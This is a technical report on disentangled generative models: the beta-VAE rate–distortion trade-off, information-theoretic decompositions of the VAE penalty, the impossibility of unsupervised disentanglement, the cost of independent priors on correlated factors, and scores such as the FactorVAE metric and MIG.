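# The trade-off between interpretability and generation quality in disentangled generative models, and how it is measured

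## Generative models, latent spaces and the suspected cost of interpretability

A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs of faces, and produces new examples that resemble them. Many image models compute a picture from a list of numbers called the latent code. In a disentangled generative model, each number in the code corresponds to a single recognisable property of the picture, such as hair colour or the angle of the head. Researchers want such models because a person could read what a code represents and change one property without changing the others. Early models of this kind produced blurred images, and much of the later literature treats lower image quality as a consequence of making the code readable.

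### Latent codes and the networks that decode them

A generator might compute a portrait from ten numbers, which together specify a point in a ten-dimensional latent space. To make a new face, the program draws ten numbers at random from a fixed distribution, called the prior, and runs the generator on them. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, which means that each number comes independently from a bell curve centred on zero. This procedure doesn't give the individual numbers a meaning, so in an ordinary generator, raising the third number might make the face older, darken the hair and brighten the background all at once.

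The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, has two networks. The encoder maps a photograph to a distribution over codes, and the decoder maps a code back to an image. A plain autoencoder has the same two parts and is trained only to reproduce its input. Its latent space has no particular structure, so a randomly drawn code usually decodes to nonsense, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. The VAE adds a term that ties the codes to the prior. For each training image $x$ with code $z$, training maximises

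$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(x|z)$ the decoder's and $p(z)$ the prior. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it penalises codes that stray from the prior. The penalty makes random draws decode to plausible faces, but it also limits how much the code can record about any one photograph.

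Lai and colleagues list limited sharpness among the practical weaknesses of VAEs. Part of the reason is that the reconstruction term penalizes errors in each pixel. If the code does not record where each strand of hair falls, the decoder minimizes its expected penalty by outputting the average of all the possible arrangements, which is a smooth patch.

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, trains two networks against each other instead of comparing images pixel by pixel. The generator turns a random code into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Training improves the discriminator's classifications while adjusting the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. Blurred faces are easy to classify as fake, so averaging doesn't help the generator. With the best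 possible discriminator, training the generator amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance, between the distributions of real and generated images. GANs can produce high-quality images, but their training is unstable and they sometimes leave out whole regions of the data. A basic GAN also lacks an encoder, so it has no direct way to find the code for a given photograph.

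Diffusion models build the image gradually. During training, the program adds Gaussian noise to a photograph in increasing amounts until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the damage. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, so that coarse structure appears first and fine detail later. Flow matching is a close relative with a particularly simple recipe, which *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) sets out as follows. Pair a photograph $x$ with a random noise image $\epsilon$ and mix them:

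$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is all noise, at $t=1$ it is the photograph, and in between it moves in a straight line with constant velocity $x-\epsilon$. A network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict that velocity by minimising the squared error. Many photograph–noise pairs could have produced the same mixture, so the best prediction is the average of their velocities. This averaging need not blur the final picture, because the network predicts again at every step, after the earlier steps have narrowed the possibilities. Lai and colleagues show that diffusion and flow models both rely on a learned velocity field that carries a simple distribution to the data distribution.

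These models start from noise with as many numbers as the image has colour values (12,288 for a portrait of 64 by 64 pixels), and at no stage do they use a short code of ten numbers. Many systems run the diffusion inside the latent space of an autoencoder. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this method, called latent diffusion, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first train an autoencoder that shrinks each side of the image by a chosen factor and discards detail that the eye hardly notices, then train the diffusion model on the compressed version. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes an image generator and editor that applies flow matching in the same kind of space. Each code in such a space is a grid with one short vector for each position in the picture. It works as a compressed image, and no entry in the grid stands for hair colour. The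 term "latent space" is correct for both this grid and the ten-number code, but a person could hope to interpret individual numbers only in the ten-number code.

### Disentangled, understandable and controllable codes

A factor of variation is a property that differs between examples in the data, such as age, hair colour, head angle or lighting in portraits. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) reports that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted, but that the competing definitions share the intuition that a change in one factor should change one element of the code. In this report, a code is disentangled if each latent variable carries information about at most one factor.

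*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives a precise causal definition of disentanglement. A code is disentangled if each latent variable has a factor that, when held fixed, keeps the variable unchanged even if all the other factors are forcibly changed. If one variable in the face generator corresponds to age, then changing the hair colour, pose or lighting while age is held fixed must not change that variable. The definition does not require the factors to be statistically independent in the data. Grey hair is more common among older people, but hair colour and age can each change without the other.

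People cannot always understand a disentangled code, though papers often assume they can. Marconato and colleagues point out that the definition of disentanglement does not limit how a variable depends on its factor. For example, a variable could encode only head angle, with 0.1 for a left profile, 0.2 for a right profile and 0.3 for a frontal view. It would be perfectly disentangled, but a person changing its value with a slider could not predict the next view. They therefore also require the variable to rise or fall steadily with its factor, and call the combination alignment.

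Even an orderly variable can track something people have no word for. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) gives the example of share prices, for which the most independent latent variable might blend public opinion, consumer confidence and expectations about interest rates. Three separate variables would be easier to interpret, although they move together. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) likewise observes that the concepts people use are often not independent, whereas disentangling methods look for independent factors.

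In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how closely disentanglement matches people's understanding of a model. Participants adjusted five controls, one for each latent variable, until an image matched a target to 90 per cent. They could give up on a question after 30 seconds. On dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, 15 participants worked with each of three models. They solved 75 per cent of the questions when the controls were the true factors, 51 per cent with a VAE and 15 per cent with a plain autoencoder. The models ranked in the same order on disentanglement scores. However, the VAE's differences from the other two were only marginally significant, and participants rated it almost as hard to use as the plain autoencoder (6.4 against 6.9 on a seven-point scale, with 4.2 for the true factors).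 So disentanglement and understanding go together when the factors are familiar ones such as size and position, but a partly disentangled code may feel little easier to use than an entangled one.

Control is a third property, and it depends on the decoder as much as on the code. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder without an encoder. They gave it the exact horizontal and vertical coordinates of a bright spot, encoded separately, and trained it to draw the spot at that place. The spots in the training images covered a square ring and left out the middle, so every horizontal and every vertical position appeared in training, but many combinations did not. For positions in the missing region, the decoders typically drew several spots, overlaying memorized training images that shared one coordinate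 or the other. The later layers had mixed the two factors together again. Decoders succeeded when the researchers changed the architecture or the training data so that each coordinate had to appear directly in the image. The task is far simpler than drawing faces, but a face generator could fail in the same way. Even with separate variables for age and beard, it may not produce a convincing bearded octogenarian if the training set had none.

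Users can also control a model's output without a disentangled code. In the latent diffusion models of Rombach and colleagues, a second network converts a text prompt into vectors that feed into the layers of the denoiser. A user can ask for red hair and get it, even though no single latent variable represents hair colour. Responding well to requests is therefore not evidence that a model's code is disentangled.

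### Test data with known factors

Most measurements of disentanglement come from a handful of image collections whose makers controlled every factor.

| Data set | Images | Content | Labelled properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | White 2D shapes on black | Shape, size, rotation, horizontal and vertical position |
| Shapes3D | 480,000 | A 3D object in a coloured room | Floor, wall and object colour, size, shape, viewing angle |
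| Cars3D | 17,568 | Rendered car models | Car type, camera elevation, camera direction |
| MPI3D | 1,036,800 per version | An object on a robotic arm | Object colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour, two arm angles |
| CelebA | 202,599 | Photographs of celebrities | 40 attributes, such as hair colour and age |

In the first four sets, the factors describe each image completely, except for accidental variation in the photographs in the real-image version of MPI3D. The sets also cover the combinations of factor values systematically. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) reports that dSprites has 737,280 images, one for each combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis. An experimenter can pick two images that differ only in rotation, encode both, and see what changed in the latent variables,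 which would be impossible without known factors.

CelebA supports a weaker test because its attributes do not fully describe each photograph, as *Disentanglement of Latent Representations via Causal Interventions* (2023) notes, and it does not include images of the same face with one property changed. A latent variable that changed both the smile and the background could appear disentangled if the labels recorded only the smile. Known factors also matter for choosing among models. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and that they could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

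Most images in the controlled datasets are small, simple renderings, which limits what they can show about image quality. To address this, *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real scene and two simulated versions of it. The photographs were taken in an enclosed platform where a robotic arm moved 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. The study trained 270 models. Reconstruction was worst on the real photographs, and encoders trained on the simulations transferred poorly to them. Results from rendered shapes may therefore be a poor guide to photographs, while CelebA is a serious test of realism but allows only part of the disentanglement to be measured. Much of the evidence on the trade-off has to combine exact disentanglement scores on easy images with approximate scores on hard ones.

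### The suspected trade-off and four possible answers

Uppal, Takida and colleagues (2025) open *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* with the common view that disentangled and interpretable codes "typically come at the cost of generation quality". They explain this using the beta-VAE, a VAE that gives extra weight to the penalty tying codes to the prior. This encourages the latent variables to separate, but it also removes information about individual images, so reconstructions drift towards an average.

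That account concerns reconstruction, the copying of a given photograph through the code. A model can reconstruct photographs well and still generate new faces poorly, or the reverse. Rombach and colleagues found that one type of autoencoder sometimes led to better generated samples even though it reconstructed photographs slightly less well. A reported loss of quality in either reconstruction or generation therefore does not establish a loss in the other.

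The evidence could support any of four answers. One is that making a model interpretable unavoidably reduces generation quality. Ten readable numbers cannot record every freckle in a photograph of a face, and if a readable code must be short, no training method can recover the missing detail from that code alone.

The loss of generation quality may instead come from particular training methods, especially the heavier penalty in the beta-VAE. Uppal and colleagues build on this possibility by using a diffusion model to restore the information that the penalty removes. They report disentanglement on a par with specialised methods and images comparable to those of leading generators.

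Disentanglement may also be possible without any loss of generation quality. *IB-GAN* (2025) presents a GAN whose latent variables captured head angle, gender and skin tone on CelebA. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images lie from real ones, was well below that of several VAEs and comparable to that of other GANs. The advantage over VAEs is weak evidence, since adversarial training gives sharper images whether or not the code is disentangled. The comparison with other GANs is stronger evidence, though the best test would be a comparison with the same network trained without the disentangling constraint.

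Finally, structure in the code might improve the images. Uppal and colleagues emphasize the trade-off, but they also cite earlier research in which deliberately learned representations helped both generation and editing. A generator that receives the head angle as a separate input does not have to infer it, and might use the saved capacity to model the rest of the face.

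## How a disentangling penalty costs a VAE detail, and which costs are unavoidable

Higgins and colleagues introduced the beta-VAE in 2016. Written as a quantity to minimise, and averaged over the training images, the objective of an ordinary VAE is $D + R$, where

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[-\log p(x|z)],\qquad R=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\big].$$

The distortion $D$ is the reconstruction error. The rate $R$ is the average divergence between the encoder's output and the prior, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The beta-VAE minimises

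$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = D + \beta R$$

instead. Setting β to 1 gives back the VAE, and researchers who want disentangled codes usually set it higher.

### Why a heavier penalty raises the reconstruction error

The rate limits how much the code can record about an image. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess et al., 2018) explains this by treating each latent variable as a noisy channel. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the code is the mean plus random noise of that variance. If every image gets mean 0 and variance 1, the output matches the prior, the rate is zero, and the decoder receives only noise. To make images distinguishable, the encoder has to move their means apart or shrink the noise, and both raise the rate.

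A larger β can never lead to a higher rate at the optimum. Let $(D_1,R_1)$ be the best pair for a weight $\beta_1$, and $(D_2,R_2)$ the best pair for a larger weight $\beta_2$. Each pair is at least as good as the other under its own weight, so

$$D_1+\beta_1R_1\le D_2+\beta_1R_2 \quad\text{and}\quad D_2+\beta_2R_2\le D_1+\beta_2R_1.$$

Adding the two lines gives $(\beta_2-\beta_1)(R_2-R_1)\le 0$, so $R_2\le R_1$. The first line then gives $D_2\ge D_1$. A heavier penalty therefore never raises the rate, and whenever it lowers the rate, it raises the reconstruction error.

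A small example shows which details go first. Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Rate VAE*, study a VAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear, because it has an exact solution. Suppose that the data consist of three independent Gaussian components with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, and that the decoder assumes noise of variance 0.1. If an average squared error $d_i$ remains in a component of variance $\lambda_i$, that component adds $d_i/(2\times0.1)$ to the distortion term, apart from a constant. The smallest rate that achieves this error is $\tfrac12\ln(\lambda_i/d_i)$. Training therefore minimises

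$$\frac{d_i}{0.2}+\frac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{d_i}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $d_i=0.1\beta$. The optimal error never exceeds $\lambda_i$, because the decoder can achieve that error without any information by always outputting the component's average. The optimal error is therefore the smaller of $0.1\beta$ and $\lambda_i$.

| β | Squared error left in the three components | Total | Rate (nats) | Components still in the code |
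|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.45 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.08 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.61 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 40 | 4.00, 1.00, 0.25 | 5.25 | 0 | 0 |

Raising β from 1 to 4 saves 1.84 nats and more than triples the error. The third component disappears from the code once β reaches 2.5, where β times the noise variance equals the component's variance. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) derives the same threshold for linear models in general. Photographs have many such weak components. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* that a few directions in pixel space account for most of the variation between natural images, and that a VAE trained on pixel error uses its limited rate on those and blurs the rest.

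Only the product of β and the noise variance matters in this solution, so β = 4 with noise variance 0.1 leaves the same errors as β = 1 with noise variance 0.4. In *β-VAE Reproducibility*, Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) make the same point about any VAE trained on squared error with fixed noise. The same β can therefore be a much harsher penalty in one study than in another.

The example also depends on holding the noise fixed. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) proves that if the linear decoder learns its own noise covariance, the code loses all its information for any β above 1. For a single component, the best-fitting noise variance equals the remaining error $d$, and substituting it into the objective leaves $\tfrac12(1-\beta)\ln d$ plus a constant. When β exceeds 1, this quantity falls as $d$ grows, so the best solution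 has the largest possible error and a code that carries no information.

Deep networks usually degrade more gradually. According to Vu and colleagues, the networks' disentanglement scores tend to peak at an intermediate β and then fall, because a code with no information about the image has none about the factors. Beyond the peak, raising β worsens both reconstruction and disentanglement, so there is no longer a trade-off between them.

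Fil and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, using FID (lower is better). FID was 171.1 at β = 1, 221.1 at β = 4 and 266.5 at β = 10. Lowering β below 1 had mixed results: β = 0.1 gave a worse FID on CIFAR-10 (197.8) but the best one on the related CIFAR-100 (132.1, against 163.5 at β = 1). They used only two random seeds for these experiments. They also cite a CIFAR-10 score of 29.3 for WGAN-GP, a GAN of about the same age. The comparison is rough, since they describe FID as a measure of reconstruction quality and a GAN has no reconstructions. Even so, the plain VAE (β = 1) was further from the GAN than from the VAE with β = 10, which suggests that the disentangling penalty did not cause much of the poor quality of early VAEs.

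How much detail a disentangling penalty removes also depends on how the loss measures error. Many recent VAEs combine pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images. Strano and colleagues prove that, after suitable rescaling, the ideal code for such a loss never needs a higher rate than the ideal code for pixel error. A reconstruction with nearly the right pixels also has nearly the right features, but so can one with quite different pixels, so more reconstructions have a low perceptual loss. When they trained VAEs on CelebA and Tiny-ImageNet at five values of β, the rate at each β fell as they gave more weight to perceptual or adversarial losses. A code too short to record the position of every strand of hair may still be long enough to produce a convincing hair texture.

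### What the penalty contains

The rate combines three quantities, and only one of them measures dependence between the latent variables. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes over the whole training set, which researchers call the aggregated posterior. For any code,

$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)}=\log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}+\log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}+\sum_j\log\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)},$$

because the intermediate terms cancel when the prior treats the variables as independent. Averaging over images and codes gives the decomposition that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced:

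$$R=\underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{mutual information}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{dimension-wise KL}}.$$

Mutual information measures how much information the code carries about each image, and reconstruction depends on it. Total correlation measures how far the latent variables are from being independent across the training set. In a face model, it would be high if two variables both rose with age. The dimension-wise KL measures how far each variable's own distribution is from the bell curve used as the prior. The beta-VAE multiplies all three by β, so it penalises useful information about the image as heavily as dependence between variables.

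In the three-component example, the whole rate is mutual information. The other two terms are zero because the optimal latent variables are already independent at β = 1 and each has the prior's distribution. Raising β to 4 removes 1.84 nats of information about the data without making the latent variables more independent. Real images are more complicated, but the example shows that a beta-VAE can lose detail without gaining any independence.

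### Attempts in 2018 to avoid the loss

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argued that disentangling may not require any extra penalty on mutual information. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and adds a penalty on total correlation alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FactorVAE}}=D+R+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

Computing the last term, the total correlation, exactly would take a pass through the whole training set at every step, so a classifier is used to estimate it. Each training step encodes a batch of images and makes a second batch by shuffling each latent variable separately across the codes, so one code might combine the first number from one face with the second number from another. Shuffling preserves the distribution of each variable but breaks any dependence between them. The classifier, a small network, learns to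 tell the real codes from the shuffled ones, and the total correlation is estimated from its output probabilities. Training then adjusts the encoder to make the two batches harder to tell apart.

The beta-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues has an equivalent objective, but it estimates the total correlation from weighted samples within each batch and so needs no second network. On dSprites and a set of synthetic faces, it balanced disentanglement against the ordinary VAE objective better than the beta-VAE did. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on mutual information, performance hardly changed. This supports the view that the pressure towards independence produces most of the disentanglement in these models.

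Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with the beta-VAE at equal reconstruction error, so that a higher disentanglement score could not simply result from accepting more error. On dSprites, where both models had an error of about 45, FactorVAE's mean disentanglement score was about 0.82 (with γ = 40) and the beta-VAE's was about 0.73 (with β = 4), where 1 is a perfect score. On Shapes3D, the best mean scores were similar, and FactorVAE's error was 1.5 per cent lower (3515 against 3570).

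These figures come from small rendered images and measure only reconstruction. The dSprites figures are averages over ten random seeds, and neither method reliably captured shape on that dataset. Still, the figures show that part of the beta-VAE's loss in reconstruction quality was avoidable even with 2018 networks.

Kim and Mnih note that a low total correlation is not enough for disentangling. If the encoder ignores the image and always outputs the prior, the latent variables are perfectly independent, but the code contains no information about the image. Reports of low total correlation therefore need to include the reconstruction error.

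Burgess and colleagues took a different approach and relaxed the limit on the rate during training. Their objective is

$$D+\gamma\,|R-C|,$$

where $C$ is a target for the rate and γ is large enough (they used 1,000) to keep the rate close to it. On dSprites, $C$ rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps.

Burgess and colleagues based the schedule on an experiment with a simplified model, which received the true factors through noisy channels and learned how much of each to let through. Below about 5 nats, the model transmitted only the shape's position, because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place spoils more pixels than drawing it at the wrong angle. The reconstructions showed the right size at 7.3 nats, the right kind of shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8. They reasoned that a VAE with a slowly rising target would also learn the factors one by one and keep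 the earlier ones separate.

The resulting models separated position, size, shape, rotation and colour on a coloured version of dSprites. Their reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye, but the paper has no numerical comparison with a beta-VAE of equal quality. The approach suggests that a tight limit may help organise a code early in training and stop helping once the factors have separated.

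### A short code limits reconstruction but not generation

Some loss follows from the length of a code alone. Bae and colleagues give the bounds

$$H-D\le I(x;z)\le R,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the data, a measure of how much there is to record. It follows that $D\ge H-R$, whatever the decoder or training method. The bound applies to any code with rate $R$, however its coordinates relate to hair colour or age, so an entangled code of the same rate faces the same limit.

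The same inequality allows excellent generated images. A decoder that can model the whole distribution of photographs by itself can ignore the code, so that the rate is zero and the distortion equals $H$. It cannot copy a particular photograph, but every new image it draws comes from the right distribution. A low rate therefore produces blurred samples only if the decoder cannot supply the missing detail. Bae and colleagues mention the unused latent code as a known problem with powerful decoders.

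### Changing the coordinates without changing the images

Disentanglement concerns the coordinates of the code, and a decoder can work with many different coordinates. Suppose that a face generator has two independent standard Gaussian variables, and that $z_1$ controls only age and $z_2$ only head angle. Define

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussian variables. A new decoder can take $u_1$ and $u_2$, solve the two equations for $z_1$ and $z_2$, and run the old decoder on them. It generates the same faces with the same probabilities, so FID and every other measure of the images must be the same for both generators, even though changing $u_1$ alters age and head angle together.

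The construction also works in reverse. If an entangled generator produces good images and some invertible change of coordinates separates its factors, building that change into the decoder yields a disentangled generator with the same images. Disentanglement therefore does not by definition require a loss of quality. In practice, quality can still drop if the network is too small to compute the change of coordinates, or if the training method used to find it degrades the images.

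The search is hard because the images alone do not determine the right coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove this for any code with at least two independent continuous variables. Their theorem establishes that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and

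$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

at almost every point. Changing any one of the old variables thus changes all of the new ones.

The proof generalises the rotation above to variables that need not be Gaussian. It first replaces each variable by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and then converts each percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve. The resulting Gaussian distribution is equally wide in all directions, so any rotation or reflection leaves it unchanged. Locatello and colleagues apply a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries, so each new variable depends on all the old ones, and then undo the first two steps.

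For two uniform variables, one such matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\-0.6&-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The point (0.5, 0.841) has bell-curve values (0, 1). The matrix sends these to (−0.6, −0.8), which correspond to the percentiles (0.27, 0.21). The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. The original points differ only in the second variable, but the new points differ in both.

Suppose that a learning method is trained only on images and finds a code that perfectly separates the variables $z$. The generator with variables $f(z)$ produces the same images with the same probabilities, but the code is entangled with respect to that generator. The method cannot determine from the images which generator made them. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data. Their theorem limits what a method can find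 without labels, but it does not imply that disentanglement reduces image quality.

VAEs nevertheless often separate some factors without labels, partly because of the encoder. A standard VAE encoder adds independent noise to each latent variable, so the training objective can differ between latent coordinates that give identical images. In the three-component example at β = 1, the best noise variances for the first two latent variables are 0.025 and 0.1. If those two variables are rotated by 45 degrees, the ideal noise is correlated between them, and the encoder cannot produce correlated noise. Its best substitute makes the objective worse by 0.22 nats per data point, although the decoder generates the same data as before. If the two components had equal variance, the rotation would not change the objective, and training would not favour either set of coordinates.

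*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) found that disentanglement on dSprites broadly increased with β when the encoder used independent noise, but showed no such trend when the noise could be correlated. So the separation in VAEs depends partly on independent noise, a simplification that researchers originally made for convenience. The separation matches human concepts only if those concepts line up with the directions that the objective favours.

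### Correlated factors and the loss that no training method can remove

The changes of coordinates so far could keep the latent variables independent because the factors themselves were independent. Many real factors depend on each other. Suppose that 45 per cent of a set of portraits show older people with grey hair, 45 per cent show younger people with other hair, and the two remaining combinations make up 5 per cent each. A generator has one latent variable for age and one for hair, and draws them independently.

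The best it can do is to match the overall share of each attribute, which is one half. Every combination then appears in a quarter of the samples. The divergence from the data is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.45}{0.25}+0.1\ln\frac{0.05}{0.25}\approx 0.37\text{ nats}.$$

Any other pair of independent probabilities gives a larger value. Since age group and hair colour are visible in the portrait, the distribution of whole images is also at least this far from the data. Half of the samples show combinations that make up only a tenth of the training set. Better networks and longer training cannot change these figures, which depend only on the attributes and the requirement to draw them independently.

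A weaker correlation causes a smaller loss. If the four shares were 30, 20, 20 and 30 per cent, the same calculation would give only 0.02 nats.

An entangled generator avoids the loss entirely. Its first variable sets the age to older or younger with equal probability. Its second variable sets whether the hair colour is the usual one for that age, which it is with probability 0.9. The two variables are independent, and the four combinations of age and hair colour appear in exactly the right proportions. But changing only the first variable changes both age and hair colour.

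*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for continuous factors. If the latent variables are independent under the prior, the factors are dependent, and a smooth invertible map connects the two, then a model can reach the best possible likelihood only if its code is entangled.

They also trained 4,260 models on data with artificial correlations. One experiment used a version of Shapes3D in which object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated. Of 180 models, even the one with the best disentanglement score mixed the two factors in two latent variables. One variable followed the main trend, in which size and angle change together, and the other captured deviations from it.

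Weaker dependence between factors does not always have this effect. Chen and colleagues trained the beta-TCVAE on faces with two pose factors, where the most common combination was at most four times as frequent as the rarest. Some runs still found a disentangled code, though runs were less likely to succeed overall than with evenly sampled poses.

The unavoidable loss affects the mix of generated images and need not blur any single image. A portrait of a young person with grey hair can be sharp, but FID can still get worse if the model generates too many such portraits, because FID compares whole sets of images. Some users may want these rare combinations. Träuble and colleagues argue that a good model should be able to vary a person's foot length independently of height, even though the two are strongly correlated.

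A generator can also keep the variables separate without sampling them independently. If it draws age and hair colour together, using the four shares in the data, it reproduces the right mixture, and a user can still change either variable alone. The causal definition of Marconato and colleagues permits this. The 0.37 nats therefore result from combining separate variables with an independent prior.

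A penalty on total correlation discourages the code from matching the true factors when those factors are correlated. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even complete labels do not help a method that requires the parts of the code to be independent, and it proposes requiring conditional independence instead. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) relaxes the penalty by applying it only between groups of variables. For example, a point's two coordinates may then depend on each other while remaining independent of its colour.

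Other methods drop the independence penalty. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that mixing parts of different codes yields valid images. When the experimenters correlated up to three pairs of factors in Shapes3D, one disentanglement score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80, over three random seeds. The differences are smaller than the variation between seeds in the uncorrelated case, so there is no sign of a serious failure. However, the experiment covers only simple rendered scenes.

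If two factors never vary separately in the data, changing the penalty is not enough. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) derives conditions under which a model can identify the factors without labels, including that the data contain a rich enough set of factor combinations. Temperature and altitude, for instance, may not appear in every physically possible combination. A method needs outside information to tell such factors apart. Träuble and colleagues found that a small number of labels could correct an entangled code after training, and that pairs of images differing in only a few factors could help during training.

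## How disentanglement is scored

When Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with the beta-VAE at equal reconstruction error, they measured disentanglement with a score they had designed. Researchers now use several such scores, some of which measure two other properties. A code is compact if each factor appears in only one latent variable, and informative if the code as a whole is enough to predict the factors. If two variables in a face code record only head angle, the code can be disentangled but is not compact. If one variable records both head angle and hair colour and no other variable records either, the code is compact but not disentangled.

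To compute any of the standard scores, the experimenter runs images with known factors through the encoder and records the resulting latent variables beside the labels. The scores don't use the decoder, so a good score does not guarantee that changing one latent variable will change only one factor in the generated image.

### Fixing one factor at a time

The FactorVAE score is based on the expectation that if a factor stays fixed, the latent variable that carries it should too. Kim and Mnih compute it as follows.

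1. Choose a factor, such as head angle, and draw a batch of images that share one value of it while all the other factors vary at random.
2. Encode the batch and divide each latent variable by its standard deviation over the whole data set. Without this step, a variable with a naturally small range would always seem to vary least.
3. Find the latent variable with the lowest variance in the batch, and record it together with the fixed factor.
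4. Repeat this for many batches and all factors, then assign each latent variable to the factor that it accompanied most often.

The score is the share of batches in which this assignment gives the right factor. A score of 1 means the variable that varies least always identifies the fixed factor. The score measures disentanglement, not compactness. If two latent variables both track head angle, the vote assigns both to head angle and the score does not fall. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) points out that a random code does not score 0. With five equally frequent factors, a majority vote is right at least a fifth of the time.

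Higgins and colleagues proposed an earlier score along with the beta-VAE. It fixes one factor, averages the differences between pairs of codes, and trains a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor from those averages. Kim and Mnih found a model of dSprites that ignored rotation and still scored 100 per cent when shape was left out of the test. The classifier could predict "rotation" whenever the variables for position and size were all changing. Kim and Mnih's own score also fixes one factor, but it avoids this problem by identifying the factor from the latent variable that varies least.

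### Comparing the two best latent variables

Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG) together with the beta-TCVAE. It uses the mutual information $I(z_j;v_k)$ between latent variable $z_j$ and factor $v_k$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a factor with discrete values, this lies between 0 and the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$. Dividing by the entropy gives the share of the factor that the variable carries:

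$$N_{jk}=\frac{I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

On dSprites, horizontal and vertical position each have 32 equally common values, which gives each an entropy of 3.47 nats. Size has 6 values and an entropy of 1.79 nats. Without the division by entropy, each position factor would count almost twice as much as size.

For each factor, MIG subtracts the second-largest share from the largest and then averages over the $K$ factors:

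$$\text{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(N_{j_k k}-\max_{j\ne j_k}N_{jk}\Big),\qquad j_k=\arg\max_j N_{jk}.$$

The largest share alone would not show whether other variables also encode the factor. When MIG is 1, each factor has one latent variable that determines it completely, and no other variable contains information about it. MIG therefore measures compactness combined with informativeness, so halving every share in the table would halve the score.

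A single latent variable could still carry several factors. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that, for simple data on reaching movements, all the factors can collect in one latent variable when β is large, and MIG becomes large. The study excluded such models from its comparisons.

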